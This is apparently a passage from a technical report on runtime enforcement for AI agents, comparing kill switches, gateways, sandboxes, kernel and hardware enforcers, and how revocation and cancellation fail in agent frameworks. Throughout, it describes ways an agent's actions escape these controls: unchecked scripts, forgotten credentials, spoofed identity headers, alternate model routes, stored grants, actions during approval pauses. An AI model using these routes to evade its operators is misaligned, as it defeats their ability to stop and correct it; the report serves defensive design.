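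Their rewrite of the kernel shows why Anderson wanted a small mechanism. They moved it from Python to Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, and found no unexpected differences when they compared the two versions on 1,000 requests. After deployment, a daily comparison found nine differences that routine sampled checks had missed, including some in the decisions themselves.

In the part of the policy that operators can change, an empty set of patterns permits everything on the path it covers, which goes against fail-safe defaults. The kernel treats this as a privileged setting, but someone with that privilege could still open the path by deleting the patterns by mistake.

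### Why it matters who asks for permission

Dobrin and Chmiel object to rival designs mainly because they rely on the agent's own runtime to request permission. In Galileo's Agent Control, developers mark the functions they want to govern, and the software raises an error inside the agent's process if a call breaks a policy. Unmarked functions run unchecked. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit hooks into agent frameworks in a similar way.

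Microsoft's Authorization Fabric, a design from a community blog post, moves the decision to a separate service. The agent's runtime, or other software in the same trust domain, still has to contact that service and obey the answer. The design requires builders to make every path to the tools go through this step. Dobrin and Chmiel reply that telling builders to do this does not guarantee that they will.

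They also criticise the draft standard by Kasselman and colleagues, because the agent holds the token that authorises its actions and decides when to use it. This criticism is less convincing, because the receiving system is outside the agent's runtime and, if it requires a token, will refuse an agent that doesn't present one. The more serious problem is that a valid token for changing prices lets the agent set a price of $1 as well as a sensible one.

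A version of the same objection applies to the kernel. It controls the only path to a tool only if the operator has closed all the others. Its build process rejects an installation that lacks any of the four checkpoints, but an installation with all four may still have a route around them, such as the pricing agent's forgotten database key. A background process looks for actions that skipped the checkpoints, but it can find them only after the agent has acted.

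### Combining several controls

Many companies will want several controls on the same action, such as controls on permissions, spending and the quality of the data behind it. Controls that can only stop the action are easy to combine. Schneider showed that monitors used together enforce all their rules at once. *One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026) shows what can go wrong when a control changes an action instead of stopping it.

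In Besanson's simulation, a purchasing agent proposes an order, and separate controls check its authority, its budget and its data. If the data control finds a bad unit cost, it substitutes a trusted one, which changes the value of the order. In one case the value rose from 31.06 to 40.02, above the agent's limit of 35.54. The authority control had already approved the original order, so a system that ran each check only once went ahead with the corrected one. When Besanson ran all the checks again on the corrected order, the system held it for review.

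In one run of 10,164 decisions, checking only once let 239 such violations through. Besanson had deliberately set the limits between the old and new values, so this doesn't show how common the problem is in real companies. When he repeated the checks after each correction, he found no violations in any of 30 runs.

The sequence of corrections also matters. Besanson added a control that shrinks an order to fit the remaining budget, and compared the results of correcting the cost before and after shrinking the order. The results differed in 86 of 243 combinations of quantities, costs and budgets. A system that shrinks the order first may use the wrong cost, and nothing checks the budget again after the cost is corrected.

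A kill switch needs an absolute veto, which some ways of combining controls don't provide. Suppose three controls each contribute a third of a score, and the system allows any action that scores at least 0.6. The kill switch gives the pricing agent zero, but the other two controls give it full marks. The total is about 0.67, so the stopped agent's action goes ahead. Besanson proves that a weighted score can override a veto exactly when

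$$\tau \le \max_j \sum_{i\neq j} w_i$$

where $\tau$ is the passing score and $w_i$ is the weight of control $i$. The right-hand side is the highest score an action can get when one control gives it zero. It is simpler to block the action whenever any control with veto power refuses it.

Adding controls also doesn't help with errors that none of them can detect. In Besanson's simulation, no control detected values that were wrong but plausible, alone or in combination. The data control stored some of them as trusted values and used them in later corrections, about 15 times per run in the daily workflow. Waiting for three consistent readings before trusting a value reduced that to 0.2 times per run. An observer that learns what is normal from an agent's past behaviour could make the same mistake if that behaviour included harm nobody noticed.

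### Delay and outages

Obsidian Security's *Runtime Enforcement Without a Gateway* (2026) explains why infrastructure teams resist routing every call through an enforcement gateway. Each call has to wait for a decision, which might add a second to a task with ten calls. If the gateway fails, every agent behind it stops. The gateway also reads prompts, responses and tool arguments, which makes it attractive to attackers. Obsidian sells an alternative, but these drawbacks are real.

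How much the delay matters depends on the enforcer and its load. In a test with 20 simultaneous requests, 99 per cent of the requests to ARYA's kernel finished within 496.9 milliseconds. On the production host, 99 per cent finished within the 10-millisecond limit. Each agent in Deochake's heartbeat test made a call about every 1.25 seconds. A delay of 10 milliseconds would lengthen that interval by less than 1 per cent, but a delay of 496.9 milliseconds would lengthen it by about 40 per cent, which users would notice.

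Outages are a bigger problem for a system that fails closed. Suppose each call needs four components, and each works 99.9 per cent of the time, independently of the others. All four are working about 99.6 per cent of the time ($0.999^4$), which leaves around 35 hours of outages a year, compared with about 9 for a single component.

Backup copies of a component reduce outages, but a stop command then has to reach every copy. A copy that missed the command would keep approving the agent's calls, so each copy should refuse requests when it can't confirm that its block list is current. Dobrin and Chmiel accept that an attacker could overload their kernel and cause an outage. Accepting that risk to prevent a bypass is sensible if the agent sets shipping prices. A hospital whose agent orders medicines could safely make the same choice only if it had staff who could take over during an outage.

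Obsidian's product works out in advance what each agent can access, then instructs the platform that runs the agent to allow or block an action. The agent's traffic does not pass through the product. In Obsidian's example, an employee without access to Salesforce uses an agent that runs on an administrator's Salesforce credentials. The token is valid, so a gateway that checks only the token would let the request through. The example shows that the decision point needs better information about users and permissions, but a gateway could use that information too.

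The product also still needs an enforcement point in the path. To block an action, the platform has to wait for Obsidian's response, so the platform does the enforcing. As of August 2026, automatic blocking worked only with Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft Copilot. Obsidian lists as an advantage that the platform keeps running if Obsidian's service fails. Unless the platform has another rule for that case, the system would then fail open, meaning agents would continue without the check.

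The Unattested Agent argues that controls outside the path will generally act too late. It compares this with network security, where companies added systems that block malicious traffic after finding that alarms alone came too late.

### Decisions based on old information

An enforcer that relies on observers may act on outdated information. An old alarm stops an agent that is now working properly, while an old approval lets a compromised agent continue. Approvals should therefore expire quickly, but a stop should last until someone with authority lifts it.

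Even a fresh approval can be out of date by the time the agent's action takes effect. Suppose the decision point approves a price change at 9:20:00.0, an operator stops the pricing agent at 9:20:00.2, and the change reaches the database at 9:20:00.3. Besanson's proof excludes this case because it assumes that nothing relevant changes between the last check and the action. The gateway can narrow the gap by checking the agent's status again as it releases the call, and the database can check once more before it saves the price. The gap closes only if the database checks the status and saves the price in a single step that a stop command can't interrupt.

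### One platform that sees and stops everything

Some vendors, including ServiceNow, sell observation and enforcement together. This makes it easier for the detector and the switch to use the same identifier for each agent, but doesn't guarantee it. MuleSoft's product, for example, has separate settings for the detector and the switch.

If the whole system becomes one trust domain, an attacker with the main administrator's account might turn off the alarms, lift the blocks and edit the log. A faulty update could also disable detection and enforcement together. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism is meant to limit this kind of dependence, because a mistake in shared machinery can harm everyone who relies on it.

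Buying the observer and the enforcer from different vendors doesn't separate them if the same login controls both. A company can also use a single platform and divide the authority within it. The account that detects threats could have permission to stop agents but not to restore them. The receiving systems could send their logs to storage that the platform's administrators can't alter. The company could keep a separate way to disable an agent's account in case the platform fails.

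The people in charge of the enforcer can also misuse it. Dobrin and Chmiel acknowledge that their kernel can't stop an operator who signs a malicious policy. They have a prototype that requires several people to sign, but it isn't ready for production. For now, one person with the operator's key can authorise actions that the kernel would otherwise refuse, and the misuse is discovered only if someone else checks the log.

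## Where can the enforcement point sit, and what does it miss there?

After separating the enforcer from the agent, an operator still has to decide where to put the enforcer. Vendors and researchers have built enforcement points in at least six places, from the agent's own program out to the company network. The further an enforcer is from the agent, the harder it is for the agent to disable, but the less detail it usually gets about each action.

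To see how the enforcement points differ, suppose the invented company's pricing agent writes and runs a script that sends the company's price list to an outside server. The model selects a single tool call, "run this script", and the script itself sends the list.

### Inside the agent's process

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit includes Python packages that developers build into the software that runs their agents. The tutorial *Kill Switch & Rate Limiting* explains the toolkit's kill switch. An operator or another part of the program calls a function with the agent's identifier, its session and one of six reasons, such as a manual stop or an attempt by the agent to exceed its privileges. The function returns a record of the kill.

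A control in this position can use the program's information about unfinished work. In the tutorial, a deployment agent is partway through creating a code change, running tests and deploying the result to a staging area when the switch stops it. The toolkit then rolls back all three steps. A gateway that only refused further calls would leave the job half done.

The examples are less convincing as evidence that the kill switch stops anything. One gives a new kill switch the names of three agents that the example never started, and the switch reports three kills. The count therefore shows how many times somebody used the switch, not how many agents stopped. In the rollback example, the caller supplies only the names of the steps, and the preview version marks every step as rolled back. A developer should check that the process has ended and the staging deployment is gone before trusting either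 record.

The toolkit also limits how fast agents can make calls. Each agent has an allowance of $C$ calls that refills at $r$ calls a second, so in $t$ seconds it can make at most $C+rt$ calls. By default, a standard agent has an allowance of 40 that refills at 20 a second. During the six-second delay of the invented company's fastest kill switch, a standard agent could make at most $40+20\times6=160$ calls. A new, untrusted agent has an allowance of 10 that refills at 5 a second, so it could make at most 40. These limits would contain a program stuck in a loop, but they wouldn't affect the pricing agent, which makes only two calls a second.

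The limiter's version for web requests takes the agent's name from a header, a field that the sender fills in. Unless another component verifies the name, an agent that writes its own requests can get a fresh allowance by changing it. A separate limit on all agents combined would still apply.

The toolkit would receive the call to run the price-list script, but the upload would happen in a separate process. An agent that can run code might also alter the toolkit. Microsoft describes the kill switch as a public preview and reserves one feature, handing unfinished work to a substitute agent, for an enterprise edition.

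### At a gateway

MuleSoft puts its switch on what it calls a model proxy, an address on the gateway through which agents reach a language model. The gateway takes the agent's identifier from a verified token, so a blocked agent can't get through just by changing a name in a header and would need another agent's valid token.

When an operator quarantines the agent, the gateway refuses its requests to the model. MuleSoft says this "stops the agent from acting", which is roughly right for an agent that needs a new reply from the model before every step. But if the model's last reply included an instruction to change a price, the harness can still carry it out. The script would also finish its upload, because it runs without the model. The agent's tokens for databases and other tools stay valid.

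The block covers only the model proxies where the customer has applied the kill switch policy. If the customer forgets one, or if the harness has a key to a model elsewhere and an open network path to it, the agent may be able to keep running on a different model. ServiceNow's gateway blocked access to tools as well as models in its April demonstration, which leaves an agent fewer ways around the block.

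An administrator can restore a quarantined agent's access from the same console, and MuleSoft says this takes seconds, so a false alarm does little harm. MuleSoft documents the switch as available now, but only on Omni Gateways that customers manage themselves.

### In a sandbox

A sandbox is a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. *NVIDIA Open Agent Safety Platform* (NVIDIA, 2026) compares it to a browser tab. Browsers became much safer when they began isolating each web page, so that a malicious page could no longer infect the rest of the computer. NVIDIA's OpenShell software applies the same idea to agents.

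According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell* product page, each sandbox has a supervisor that runs outside the agent's workload and checks the agent's outbound requests. A request to an ordinary web service goes through these steps.

1. The agent sends the request without the real key for the service.
2. The supervisor checks whether the policy allows this destination. The default is to refuse.
3. For some kinds of traffic, including MCP, the supervisor can also check the operation. It can allow the agent to read from a service but not write to it.
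4. If the request passes, the supervisor inserts the real key and forwards it.

As with MiniScope, the agent never holds a key that it could use elsewhere. The pricing agent might still find the forgotten key to the customer database in the order system, but the supervisor would block its connection to the database unless the policy allowed that destination. The script's upload would fail for the same reason, since OpenShell's restrictions also apply to code the agent generates and processes it starts.

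OpenShell includes a policy prover, which uses formal logic to check whether a set of permissions stays within a boundary the operator has defined. If it doesn't, the prover returns a specific action that the permissions allow outside the boundary, which is more useful to a reviewer than a general warning. But the prover checks a model of the permissions, so it misses any right that a service grants and the model leaves out.

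The supervisor can't detect harm that the policy permits, such as when an agent with write access to the price database sets a price of $1. Operators have to configure detailed inspection for each kind of traffic. Without it, the supervisor can presumably check where a request is going but not what it will do there. OpenShell also doesn't cover agents that run outside its sandboxes in another vendor's cloud.

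In an earlier blog post, NVIDIA wrote that OpenShell was still "being built". By late September, Gulf News described it as broadly available, and anyone can now download the code. In a later announcement, NVIDIA listed CrowdStrike, IBM and ServiceNow among its adopters but did not say how many agents they run in it or how it performs under attack.

### In the operating system's kernel

Every program on a computer needs the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. An enforcer in the kernel can therefore check what an agent's scripts do as well as what the agent does directly. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) built such an enforcer in *ActPlane* using eBPF, the technique AgentSight uses for monitoring.

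ActPlane's rules can have three effects. "Notify" lets an operation go ahead and sends the agent a message. "Block" refuses the operation before it happens. "Kill" ends the process after the operation, to prevent it from trying another route. "Block" is therefore safer than "kill" for a rule about deleting files.

The rules can also depend on what happened earlier. ActPlane could attach a label to the price list, and the label would spread to any process that reads the file, the files that process writes, and the programs it starts. A rule could then refuse outside connections from any process with that label, so the script could read the list but not send it. This is essentially Schneider's example, a ban on sending messages after reading a file, extended across several programs. However, labels accumulate, so an agent that reads one sensitive file early in a long session may have much of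 its later work blocked.

A privileged process loads the operator's rules before the agent starts. The agent can add restrictions for itself and its sub-agents while it runs, but it can't weaken the ones it inherited.

To find out how many real rules a kernel can enforce, the researchers collected the instruction files that 64 popular software projects give to coding agents. The files contained 1,361 rules, and ActPlane's approach covers 607 of them, or 45 per cent. Most of the rest concern the contents of files, and some concern how the agent should reason or communicate.

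The researchers then tested 38 of the rules in 190 sessions, 114 of which contained a violation. ActPlane detected 77.2 per cent of the violations, while two kinds of tool-call check and a filter based on a language model detected between 34 and 40 per cent. Most of ActPlane's advantage came from violations hidden in scripts and other files, where the alternatives caught almost nothing. ActPlane also interfered wrongly in 18 of the 76 sessions without a violation. A language model had translated the projects' instructions into rules, and 17 of the 18 errors came from rules that were too broad. After the model revised the rules that had failed, detection on the same sessions rose to 94.7 per cent, but this doesn't show how the revised rules would do on new ones.

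ActPlane's main score, 75.8 per cent, measures how often the agent ended up following the rule. That suits a company guiding a cooperative agent, but it's the wrong measure for a kill switch, because an operator who wants to stop an agent cares about whether the action is refused, not whether the agent then complies. When the researchers removed ActPlane's explanations and left only the refusal, it still detected 75.4 per cent of violations, but agents went on to comply in fewer than a third of those cases.

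A second test used 361 office tasks that required something harmful, such as leaking passwords. Without ActPlane, the agent caused harm in 106 of them. ActPlane stopped 78 of these cases, or 74 per cent. In the 28 it missed, the harm was in a chat message, the text of a file, or another service, where the agent changed a database or uploaded a file. ActPlane also intervened in 16 per cent of the tasks that had been safe without it.

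The test was probably easier for ActPlane than a real attack would be. A language model wrote each task's rules from the task description, which often named the files and commands involved. A description written beforehand would not include an instruction that an attacker plants in a document the agent reads later.

Zheng and colleagues found that a new rule took an average of 26.3 microseconds (millionths of a second) to reach the kernel of a running machine. This is only the propagation part of the total delay, measured on one computer, but it is tiny compared with five seconds for detection. With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane slowed a replay of an agent's work by 1.9 per cent.

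An agent can get around a rule against a particular program by writing its own version, but ActPlane can still check the files and connections that version uses. The researchers exclude attacks on the kernel. ActPlane is research software with public code, and companies would have to support it themselves.

### On separate hardware

An agent that takes over the kernel can disable an enforcer running there. NVIDIA's Sentry runs on a different processor, the BlueField-4 data processing unit (DPU), which handles a server's network traffic. In the design for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin systems, the agent runs on the main processors, and the DPU sits on the server's only path to the model.

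*Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes two main components. DOCA Tower is a gateway that decrypts the agent's traffic and checks its requests against the operator's policies. DOCA Argus examines the server's memory from outside, which can help reveal tampering with the agent's processes even if the server's own software reports no problem. Sentry can also use specialised AI models to look for changes in an agent's behaviour.

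NVIDIA claims that Sentry can contain an agent "within milliseconds", and IT-Online's *Nvidia launches OpenShell reference architecture for safe agents* (2026) repeats the claim, but no published measurement appears to support it. The speed is plausible for the final step, given how fast ActPlane is, but it is measured from when the agent tries to cross a predefined boundary. For a subtler problem, a few milliseconds would add almost nothing to the 125 seconds that the invented company needs for detection and approval.

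Sentry could block the script's upload if the traffic passes through the DPU, but a script that deletes local files needs neither the network nor the model. Argus might reveal the deletion. However, *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA*, a German news report from Hardwareluxx, describes the responses as blocking access and interrupting communication, which would probably happen too late to save the files.

WWT, a technology integrator, says that traffic on InfiniBand, a fast network that links servers for training models, does not pass through BlueField-4, although Argus can still collect some information about it. This gap matters more to an AI laboratory than to a company with a pricing agent. Hardwareluxx notes that NVIDIA supplies both the hardware that runs the agents and the hardware that controls them, and it considers Sentry's reliability an open question.

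Sentry is part of a reference design and requires supported hardware, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026). A reference design is a plan that, as The Indian Express puts it, NVIDIA's partners can build on and bring to market. On 21 October NVIDIA said that its expanded design, the OpenShell Reference Architecture, was available. A company can therefore run OpenShell on ordinary Intel or Arm machines today, but it needs servers with BlueField-4 to use Sentry. Two banks, BBVA and Santander, are exploring the design, according to IT-Online.

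### On the endpoint and the network

An endpoint is a computer on a company's network, such as an employee's laptop. CrowdStrike sells Falcon, which is software that monitors endpoints. The company's Falcon Guardian product includes an AI Kill Switch that stops an agent at a gateway, blocks it from relaunching and cuts its network access. DQChannels reports that an authorised administrator has to trigger the switch and that the product keeps an audit trail of each step.

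Preventing a relaunch also helps, because an employee or a scheduled job could otherwise start the agent again a minute later. The block applies only to the machine or group of machines an administrator chooses, so the agent may still run elsewhere if that group is too small.

Losing the network should interrupt the script if it is still uploading when an administrator uses the switch, but the script may continue if it is deleting local files. Software on the endpoint is well placed to end that process, but CrowdStrike has only planned that part, while customers can already use the rest. The switch cuts access to the company network, which may not stop an agent on a laptop at home from reaching a cloud database over the public internet. A company also can't normally install Falcon on another vendor's servers to control the agents that run there.

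### AI Passport: one company issues the scope, another enforces it

An operator with several enforcement points has to give each one the same up-to-date account of what an agent may do. ServiceNow announced a product for this, AI Passport, in October 2026. Help Net Security's *ServiceNow gives AI agents a passport* describes it as a signed credential that specifies an agent's authorised scope. ServiceNow issues the credential, and other companies' software and hardware, including OpenShell and Sentry, can enforce it.

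For the pricing agent, the arrangement would work roughly as follows.

1. ServiceNow's control tower creates a passport that allows the agent to read orders and change prices. It bases the scope on the company's inventory of systems, its policies and its recorded approvals.
2. When the agent makes a request, the enforcer verifies the signature and compares the request with the scope.
3. If the agent passes work to another agent, the authority it passes on becomes narrower.
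4. If the agent leaves its scope, the enforcer can redirect it, restrict it or stop it.
5. To withdraw the agent's authority, ServiceNow revokes the passport and the enforcers start to refuse its requests.

This is NIST's division between decision point and enforcement point, with a different company handling each. The enforcer doesn't have to trust an agent's own account of its permissions, as long as the enforcer checks the passport itself. Help Net Security describes the passport as something that agents "refer to at runtime", and if only the agent did the checking, a compromised agent could skip it.

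ServiceNow says any governance product or identity provider can issue passports. Each enforcer therefore needs a list of trusted issuers. Otherwise, an attacker could sign a passport that gives their own agent broad permissions.

As with self-contained tokens, a valid signature doesn't show whether ServiceNow has since revoked the passport, so the speed of revocation depends on how that information reaches the enforcer. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026) reports NVIDIA's claim that customers can use AI Passport to revoke access across software and hardware "within seconds". This is compatible with the claim of milliseconds for Sentry, which covers an enforcer's response to an agent on its own server. Revoking a passport also requires a message from ServiceNow to each enforcer. If the message takes five seconds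 to arrive, the pricing agent can make ten more calls.

At the time of the announcement, NVIDIA and ServiceNow were still building a production-ready enforcement system. NVIDIA has since described the integration as though it works, but it is unclear whether customers can use it yet.

### Comparing and combining the six places

| Place and system | What it can observe | What it can stop | What it misses | Status |
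|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's process: Agent Governance Toolkit | Function calls and workflow steps | Calls that go through the toolkit; it can also roll back unfinished steps | Actions inside scripts; changes to the toolkit itself | Public preview |
| Gateway: MuleSoft | Traffic between the agent and the model, with a verified identity | Further requests to the model | Tool calls already selected; scripts; other routes to a model | Available on self-managed gateways |
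| Sandbox: OpenShell | Files, processes and outbound requests | Access that the policy doesn't allow | Harm within the policy; agents outside the sandbox | Available as open-source software |
| Kernel: ActPlane | Files, programs and connections, and their order | Individual operations, or the whole process | Harmful text; changes inside other services; a compromised kernel | Research software |
| Separate hardware: Sentry | Network traffic and the server's memory | Traffic that passes through the DPU | Fast local actions; traffic on other paths | Reference design that needs BlueField-4 |
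| Endpoint and network: AI Kill Switch | Agents' instructions, communications and actions on monitored machines | Relaunches and access to the company network | Local work already under way; agents in other vendors' clouds | Available, except for ending the process on the endpoint |

A sandbox and a tool-call gateway work well together. The sandbox can block every destination except the gateway, so the agent can't bypass it, and the gateway can enforce rules about the content of a request, such as a minimum price.

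A kernel enforcer works well with checks in the receiving systems. Some of the cases ActPlane missed were changes inside another service, such as a database, which that service could have refused. The database, however, cannot stop the agent from deleting files on the agent's own machine.

The toolkit's ability to undo unfinished steps complements any of the outer controls. But if an operator revokes the agent's token before the rollback, rollback calls that use the same token will fail. The rollback should therefore run under its own identity, with permission only to undo the agent's work.

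Hardware is most useful as a backup for the sandbox and the kernel, since it may still work after an agent has broken out of both. CrowdStrike is exploring a link that would bring Argus data into Falcon, so a security team could compare the server's own reports with evidence from a separate processor.

A second control adds less when it blocks the same path as the first. If MuleSoft's gateway and Sentry both cut the pricing agent off from its model, the agent gets no new instructions from the model, but a script that is already deleting files keeps running, as it would with only one block.

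If an agent runs in another vendor's cloud, the company using it generally can't install a sandbox, a kernel program, a DPU or an endpoint sensor there. It can still revoke the agent's credentials, refuse the agent's requests at its own systems, and require the vendor to send the agent's traffic through a gateway. For the pricing agent on the company's own server, OpenShell and a minimum price in the database would stop the upload and the $1 price without new hardware.

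## What can still act after an agent's access has been revoked?

Work that an agent started can continue after an operator cancels the agent's task, ends its process and revokes its token, even if each action returns a success message. For example, at 9:15 the invented company's pricing agent asks a shared booking agent to buy an advertising slot. The booking agent reserves the slot with the seller and queues a job to pay for it at 9:30. At 9:20 the operator stops the pricing agent. The job is still in the queue, the reservation is still valid, and the booking agent has its own credentials, so it can still pay for the slot at 9:30.

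*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses "carrier" for anything that can preserve or pass on an agent's authority in this way, including queued messages, scheduled jobs, sub-agents, credentials derived from the original one, and reservations. The paper explains how little each of the operator's three success messages establishes.

| What the operator learns | What this establishes | What may still act |
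|---|---|---|
| The service acknowledged the cancellation | It accepted the request or tried to carry it out | Work under way, sub-tasks, messages already sent |
| The process ended | One program on one machine has stopped | Remote tasks, scheduled jobs, credentials held elsewhere |
| The issuer revoked the token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Derived credentials, stored approvals, work that other systems have already accepted |

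A half-completed operation can still finish after an agent's access has been revoked. Many systems prepare an action and then commit it, and some check the token only at the first stage. If the operator revokes the token between the two stages, these systems still commit the action.

Cancellation is usually a request. According to Zhu and Wang, both MCP and A2A (a protocol through which agents from different companies work together) rely on the remote service to cooperate. This is reasonable, since the work may already be too far along to stop, but it means that a service's acknowledgement of the request doesn't show that the work has stopped.

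Agents that rewrite themselves can also leave behind versions that still hold revoked permissions. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* describes a descendant that is offline when an operator revokes its ancestor's authority and later presents a grant it had stored. Restoring an old version of an agent can also revive its old permissions if the system recognises the agent by its code. The paper treats a restored version as a new agent that needs a new grant, even if every byte is the same.

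### Six agent frameworks that don't fully stop

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a software library that runs the loop between model and tools. Frameworks offer their own ways to stop an agent, such as a cancel command, a time limit, or a pause until a person approves. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested whether these controls prevent actions in six open-source frameworks.

Each test was a small program with no language model, because the aim was to test what the framework does with a given plan. The program wrote a line to a log whenever a tool acted. Khan had decided beforehand what would count as a failure, such as a log entry that appears after the framework has reported the task as cancelled.

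| Framework | Another action runs during an approval pause | An action repeats when the task resumes | A tool acts after cancellation | A tool acts after the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval step before an action | No result | Yes | Yes, but it reports the timeout only afterwards |
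| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The cancellation failures matter most for a kill switch. In the Python frameworks, they occurred when a tool ran on a separate thread, which Python can't interrupt from outside. The caller received confirmation of the cancellation, but the tool finished its action afterwards. In three of these frameworks, Khan also tried a tool that Python could interrupt, and cancellation worked. Whether "cancel" stops an action can therefore depend on how the tool was written, which the operator is unlikely to know. In LangGraph.js, a JavaScript framework, cancellation failed even when the tool was written to be interruptible.

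The frameworks also differed on time limits. OpenAI's framework doesn't let developers set its built-in time limit on a tool it couldn't interrupt, so they learn about the problem while building the agent. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in limit for a whole run, so Khan used Python's own deadline, and the tools acted after it passed.

The approval failure instead occurs because frameworks often run several branches of a task at once, and a request for approval pauses only its own branch. If an agent asks permission to close an account and emails the customer in the same step, the email goes out while the manager is still deciding, and rejecting the request can't recall it. Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows to test which actions still run during a pause. All 577 actions on other branches in the same step as the approval request ran during the pause. The 331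 actions on other branches in later steps did not run during the pause, nor did the 363 actions that followed the request on its own branch.

Khan tested whether real models trigger this by giving four of them three tasks, 100 times per task, and running their choices through LangGraph. An action went ahead during the approval pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs.

| Model | Runs with an action during the pause |
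|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 0 of 300 |

These figures measure how often a model requests a sensitive action together with a harmless one. The sensitive action went ahead every time a model did this, but Khan's program made that almost certain by always putting the approval pause on one branch and the sensitive action on another. He also chose the three tasks because they tend to produce such requests. On customer service tasks from an independent benchmark, two models made 71 batches of requests that included a sensitive action, and none included a harmless lookup. GPT-4o did put several sensitive actions together in 9 of its 52 batches. Newer models may combine actions more or less often, but the framework would still handle those combinations the same way.

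Khan found 13 public reports in which ordinary users described related failures, including a LlamaIndex task that ran to the end after its user had cancelled it. None describes an action that took effect while someone was deciding whether to approve it. Such failures may be rare, or nobody may have noticed the action or connected it with the pause.

Sturdier software solves only part of the problem. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, which records each step of a long task so it can recover from a crash. Temporal did not repeat completed actions, but a tool that never checked in with it still acted after cancellation. When the same tool checked in regularly, it detected the cancellation and did not act.

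### Khan's gate outside the framework

Khan built SoundGate, a separate program that every tool must get approval from immediately before it acts. Each request identifies the run it belongs to and includes a key that stays the same if the framework repeats the action. SoundGate checks each request in a fixed order.

1. If an operator has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released this action, refuse it as a duplicate.
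3. If a person has rejected this action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until someone decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

A cancelled tool may therefore keep computing, but it can't act. In Khan's tests, SoundGate blocked every failure he had found in the six frameworks and cut the number of actions during approval pauses from 215 to zero. The code that connects a tool to the gate takes 22 lines in Python and 42 in JavaScript. In 20 customer service conversations, the gate released all 20 legitimate changes and added about a millisecond to each, but the sample is too small to estimate how often it would interfere with normal work.

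Even a small gate was difficult to build correctly. Random testing showed that an early version could release the same action twice if a tool first requested it with approval required and then requested it again without requiring approval. Khan fixed this, used formal methods to check a model of the gate's rules, and ran extensive tests comparing the model with the running code.

The gate can't block a tool that doesn't request its approval before acting. Khan proposes that the operating system refuse all network connections except those to the gate, so that a tool someone forgot to connect to the gate fails visibly. Tools that act through shared files or other local channels need further restrictions.

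SoundGate also recognises cancelled work only by the name of its run. When the booking agent takes the advertising job from the queue, it may start a new run with a new name. The gate would then not block the payment as cancelled work unless the developers had included the old run's name with the job.

### Checking authority at the last moment

Two 2026 papers by Santos-Grueiro concern the moment when an action becomes final. As Zhu and Wang describe it, *Lingering Authority* gives a coding agent permissions for a single episode of work. After the episode closes, the monitor refuses any attempt to use them. If an approved call has not yet taken effect, the system must either complete it before closing the episode or check the permission again immediately before the call takes effect.

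*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* turns that last check into a general rule called commit-time authorization. According to Zhu and Wang, the monitor allows a lasting change only if the evidence of permission is fresh, came before the change, applies to that change and is of a kind that can authorise it. If the monitor can't confirm this, it refuses the change.

For the advertising slot, this rule would require the payment system to check at 9:30 whether the authority behind the payment still exists, regardless of any approval given at 9:15. That check would stop this payment. But because the rule covers individual actions, the operator can't use it to determine whether other jobs are still waiting, or whether every system that could act on them applies the rule.

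### Which agents should lose authority

When agents share helpers, the operator also has to work out which agents a revocation affects. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) represents delegation as a graph, with an arrow from each agent to every agent it has authorised. An agent has authority if at least one unbroken path leads to it from a trusted starting point. Under the paper's rule, withdrawing one delegation should remove authority only from agents that have no other such path.

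Let $\text{reach}(G)$ be the set of agents that have a path in graph $G$, and let $e$ be the arrow the operator withdraws. The agents that should lose authority are

$$T(e,G)=\text{reach}(G)\setminus\text{reach}(G\setminus\{e\})$$

or everyone who had a path before, minus everyone who still has one afterwards.

At the invented company, the pricing agent and a warehouse agent have each authorised the booking agent, which has authorised a calendar agent. If the operator withdraws only the pricing agent's delegation, the booking agent is still authorised through the warehouse agent, and so is the calendar agent. The formula therefore gives an empty set of agents to revoke. A simpler system that revokes everything downstream of the withdrawn delegation would stop both the booking and calendar agents and interrupt the warehouse's work.

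Revocation can instead reach too few agents when delegation crosses company boundaries. If the pricing agent authorises a forecasting agent, which authorises a supplier's stock agent, withdrawing the first delegation should affect both the forecasting agent and the stock agent. A system that checks only the company's own records would miss the supplier's agent.

Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of LangGraph workflows and inputs, 20 times each, and then withdrew delegations one at a time. In 320 cases, the agent that had received the withdrawn delegation also had another source of authority. VERA let that agent keep acting in all 320 cases, while the method of revoking everything downstream of the delegation stopped it every time. VERA's perfect score mostly follows from its definition of the right answer, so it shows that the software applies the definition correctly. The downstream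 method's failures are more informative because they occurred in workflows built on a widely used framework, although the researchers wrote those workflows.

Withdrawing several delegations at once can go wrong even when the software handles each one correctly. If the operator withdraws both the pricing agent's and the warehouse agent's delegations to the booking agent, the booking agent should lose its authority. But each withdrawal alone leaves that authority in place, because the other path remains, so software that calculates the two results separately and combines them will revoke nothing. Liu and colleagues tested this shortcut on 200 random graphs, and it missed at least one agent in about 21 per cent of the combinations they tried. An operator is most likely to withdraw many delegations together during an emergency, so the error could occur when it would do the most harm.

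VERA assumes that one source of authority is enough, so a company that requires two approvals for a payment needs a different formula. VERA also relies on other software to deliver the result to the systems that enforce it. The rule suits an operator who distrusts the pricing agent. If the booking agent itself is compromised, the operator should withdraw every delegation to it rather than keep it running to serve the warehouse.

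VERA would therefore correctly leave the booking agent running, but the agent would still have the pricing agent's job in its queue. It could pay for the advertising slot even though its only remaining authority comes from the warehouse. VERA only controls which agents may continue, so a separate mechanism has to control which of their jobs may run.

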